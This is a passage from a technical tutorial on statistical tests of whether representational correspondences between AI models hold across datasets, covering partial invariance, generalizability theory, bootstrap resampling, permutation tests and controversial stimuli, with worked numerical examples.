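You need the refitted map to judge whether 76% is good. It is good here because even a map fitted on contracts explains only 80%. Both maps should use the same number of inputs and the same fitting method, because otherwise a difference in the amount of data could look like a failure of invariance. Running the test from contracts to Wikipedia also helps, since a map fitted on narrow text cannot capture directions that hardly vary in that text.

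A map can explain nearly all the variance in model B and still miss the direction a claim is about. If the refusal direction holds 0.1% of that variance, a map could miss it completely and lose only 0.1 percentage points of variance explained. For a claim about one direction, the error along that direction is a better test.

### Reporting partial invariance

Often only part of a correspondence will carry over to new data, as with questionnaire items under partial invariance. A report on features could look like this invented example, with 1,000 matched pairs tested on four datasets.

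| Result across the four datasets | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same partner, slope and offset | 350 |
| Same partner and slope only | 300 |
| Same partner only | 150 |
| Different partner | 120 |
| Fires too rarely to test | 80 |

Here you could translate differences in activation from one model to the other for 650 pairs, but compare the features' activation levels for only 350. The report should also include where the failures occurred. If nearly all were on code, the correspondence may be metric for ordinary prose, which would be a useful finding.

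Some of the surviving pairs will have survived by luck, so their results on the four datasets used to select them will be too favorable. A fifth dataset, held out until the end, gives a fairer estimate. Dropping the failed pairs also weakens the claim from "the models share their features" to "the models share these 650 features".

### Splitting the variance of similarity scores

Claims about scores need a different test, because each score measures a pair of models. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed a suitable method, *generalizability theory*, in the 1960s and 1970s. They used it to work out how much of the variation in test scores comes from the people tested and how much from conditions such as the choice of tasks or graders. Here, pairs of models replace the people, and datasets replace the tasks.

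| Pair | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A and D | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The squared deviations of the nine scores from their overall mean of 0.6 add up to 0.30. The pair means differ from 0.6 by 0.1, 0 and −0.1, so the sum of squares for pairs is 3 × (0.01 + 0 + 0.01) = 0.06. The dataset means are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the sum of squares for datasets is 3 × (0.04 + 0 + 0.04) = 0.24. These two sums account for the full 0.30, so the *interaction*, the part of a score specific to one pair on one dataset, is zero. Every pair's score changes from dataset to dataset, but the order of the pairs stays the same.

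Now suppose A and D score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 instead.

| Source of variation | Original scores | With the new last row |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Datasets | 0.24 | 0.027 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0.213 |

The means for the three pairs are the same as before, so a paper that reported only averages would look identical. But A and D are now the least similar pair on the first two datasets and the most similar on the third.

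Generalizability theory turns these sums into two coefficients. If $\sigma_p^2$, $\sigma_d^2$ and $\sigma_{pd}^2$ are the variances due to pairs, datasets and their interaction, and a researcher averages over $n$ datasets, then

$$G=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_{pd}^2/n},\qquad \Phi=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+(\sigma_d^2+\sigma_{pd}^2)/n}$$

$G$ applies to claims about order and $\Phi$ to claims about absolute scores. Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom (2 for pairs, 2 for datasets and 4 for the interaction) gives a mean square. The interaction's mean square is its variance estimate, and subtracting it from each of the other two mean squares and dividing by 3 gives the estimates for pairs and datasets. The original scores give variances of 0.01 for pairs, 0.04 for datasets and 0 for the interaction. With a single dataset, $G$ is therefore 1 and $\Phi$ is 0.2, and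 $\Phi$ would need 16 datasets to reach 0.8. With the new last row, the estimate for pairs is slightly negative, which researchers normally treat as zero, so these scores provide no evidence of an ordering that generalizes.

The interaction can be nonzero even when the order of the pairs stays the same. In the earlier example, where a second dataset halved the gaps between three pairs, it is 0.0225. You therefore have to check whether any pairs swap places. With one score per pair and dataset, the interaction also includes sampling error, which you can estimate by scoring two halves of each dataset separately. Pairs that share a model are not independent, so three pairs that all include model A provide less evidence than three pairs with no models in common.

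Nine scores are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to support a conclusion. The 2,016 model pairs and 23 datasets in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* would suit this analysis well. The analysis would also show how much the absolute scores change across datasets, which the paper's correlations do not measure.

### Resampling the inputs

Researchers can estimate a score's margin of error with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the existing inputs, with replacement, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. Schütt and colleagues adapted the bootstrap to RSA, where the distances are not independent because each one involves two inputs. They resample the inputs, rebuild both distance tables, and leave out the distances between copies of the same input.

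When they also want to generalize to new participants, they resample both. The simple version of this counts measurement noise three times, so they combine three bootstrap variances to remove the excess:

$$\hat\sigma^2=2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{participants}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{inputs}}\right)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

In tests with recordings from mouse visual cortex, the corrected estimate was accurate with 40 or more images. For two fixed AI models, only the inputs need resampling. But if the claim is about two training methods, copies trained from different random seeds could take the place of participants.

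Repeated inputs in a bootstrap sample cause more trouble for mutual kNN. Each input has about one other copy on average, and that copy is a nearest neighbour in both models. With $k=10$, this alone gives two unrelated models a score of about 0.1, which is large compared with the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues found between vision and language models. Drawing smaller samples without replacement avoids the problem.

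Bootstrapping the difference between two model pairs' similarity scores, using the same resampled inputs for both, is also better than testing whether one score is above zero. Schütt and colleagues point out that even very different representations tend to score above zero on RSA, because the similarity of the raw inputs affects them all.

A bootstrap over inputs generalizes only to the population the inputs came from. Generalizing to new kinds of text requires resampling whole datasets, and three datasets allow only ten distinct resamples.

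### Permutation tests of loadings

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, provide a template for testing the configural and metric levels without a standard factor model. In the paper, a digital twin is a language model that uses a person's earlier survey answers to answer as that person. One study compared people's answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire with their twins' answers.

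They represent the items as a network in which the link between two items is their partial correlation, the correlation that remains after accounting for all the other items. An algorithm then groups the items into clusters. If the algorithm puts an item in its usual cluster in less than 70% of bootstrap samples, they remove the item and start again, until people and twins have the same stable clusters. If this would remove more than half the items for any personality trait, they conclude that configural invariance fails.

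The metric-level test gives each item a *network loading*, the total strength of its links within its cluster. It compares the loadings of people and twins, then repeatedly shuffles who belongs to which group and recomputes the difference. An item fails if the real difference lies outside the range that contains 95% of the shuffled differences.

One of the four language models, Gemma-4-31B-it, reproduced the five expected clusters whatever information it had about the person. But more than half of the 44 items failed the metric test, whereas chance alone would produce about two failures. In a second study with a different questionnaire, fewer than half failed. Richer information about the person improved the twins' predictions but did not produce full metric invariance.

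But network loadings are not factor loadings, and they depend on how much people differ. In the earlier immigration example, the correlations between items were 0.5 in country A and 0.8 in country B only because opinions varied more in B. The partial correlations are 0.33 and 0.44, so each item's network loading is 0.67 in A and 0.89 in B. With enough respondents, this test would reject metric invariance even though the factor loadings are identical.

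Zhang and Ma did not test the scalar level. They argue that twins' answers vary less than people's, which would automatically make the intercepts unequal. However, lower variance does not always change the intercepts. If every answer moves closer to its item's average by the same proportion, a factor model can fit the change with a smaller factor variance and smaller errors, and leave the loadings and intercepts the same. If answers move towards the middle of the scale instead, the intercepts usually change.

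Researchers have to adapt this template before using it on activations. The groups become probe datasets, and each input's activations from both models stay together when the dataset labels are shuffled. The shuffle should move whole documents rather than single tokens. Researchers also need to subtract each dataset's mean first, or a difference in offsets will affect the slopes.

The test should compare the map between the models across datasets, since the separate loadings are not unique. A map from a layer of 4,096 neurons to one of 2,304 has about 9.4 million entries, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about 470,000 false alarms if the map had not changed. It makes more sense to test one number, such as how much explained variance is lost on one dataset by using the map fitted to the other.

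Shuffling documents between datasets assumes that if the map is the same, the datasets are alike in every other respect too. If one has a much wider spread of activations than the other, the result can be misleading. Bootstrapping documents separately within each dataset avoids that assumption and gives a margin of error for the loss.

### Inputs built to separate two models

Random samples are an inefficient way to find disagreements between models that usually agree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, instead create images that two classifiers label differently. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels until, for example, one model confidently detects a 7 and no 3 while the other detects a 3 and no 7. A person cannot agree with both models about such an image, so each image is evidence against at least one of them.

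Golan and colleagues showed 30 people 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and asked how likely each image was to contain each digit. Of the nine models tested, the one that best predicted people's answers was a generative model, which estimates how probable an image would be for each possible digit. On ordinary digits alone, standard classifiers did better.

The same thing happened with small photographs, where a hybrid model that also learned the distribution of images came first overall, but a standard classifier pretrained on ImageNet was best on ordinary photographs. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of images, and 88% of the images in the digit experiment were controversial.

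To show how ordinary images can mislead, the researchers describe a model that separates pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in a photograph. Owners photograph pets with phones, and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. On photographs like these, the model would agree with people almost perfectly, even though it uses something people ignore.

Golan and colleagues compared classifications, but you could also apply the idea to representations by searching for inputs on which a map from A to B makes its largest errors. If one input in a million has a hundred times the normal error, it raises the average error by only 0.01%, and a random sample would almost certainly miss it. That input may be the most important one for a backdoor or a safety monitor.

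Constructed inputs can prove that two models differ, but not how often. Failing to find inputs on which they differ is only modest evidence of agreement, because the search may have missed them. Many of the images that separated standard classifiers looked like meaningless noise to people, so someone who only cares about ordinary text should limit the search to fluent text. Constructed inputs should be left out of the data used to fit the map, since selecting inputs by their activations can itself change the apparent loadings.

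### Choosing a cutoff

None of these tests has an agreed cutoff. Zhang and Ma's limits of 70% stability and half the items are conventions, as is the .01 change in CFI for questionnaires. A limit based on the intended use is easier to defend. For example, if a translated steering vector still works when its direction is off by 10 degrees, but not by 30, those angles are a better guide to the acceptable error than any general rule.

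Statistical significance is a poor test of whether a similarity claim survives new data, because with large samples even negligible changes are significant. Suppose one feature's activation predicts another's with a slope of about 1, and the signal and the noise have equal variance. With a million independent inputs per dataset, the difference between two slopes has a standard error of about 0.0014, so a harmless change from 1.00 to 1.01 is seven standard errors. With 100 inputs per dataset, the standard error is 0.14, and a test could easily miss a change from 1.0 to 1.2. A researcher who wants to claim invariance should instead show that the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below a limit set beforehand. A claim then can't pass merely because the sample was too small to detect a change.

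The objection that no collection of datasets covers every input is harder to answer. If a correspondence passes on three datasets drawn at random from a long list, it could still fail on as many as 63% of the datasets on the list, at 95% confidence. After 20 passes with no failures, that bound drops to 14%. These figures apply only to the kinds of data on the list, and the correspondence may fail worst on inputs nobody thought to include.
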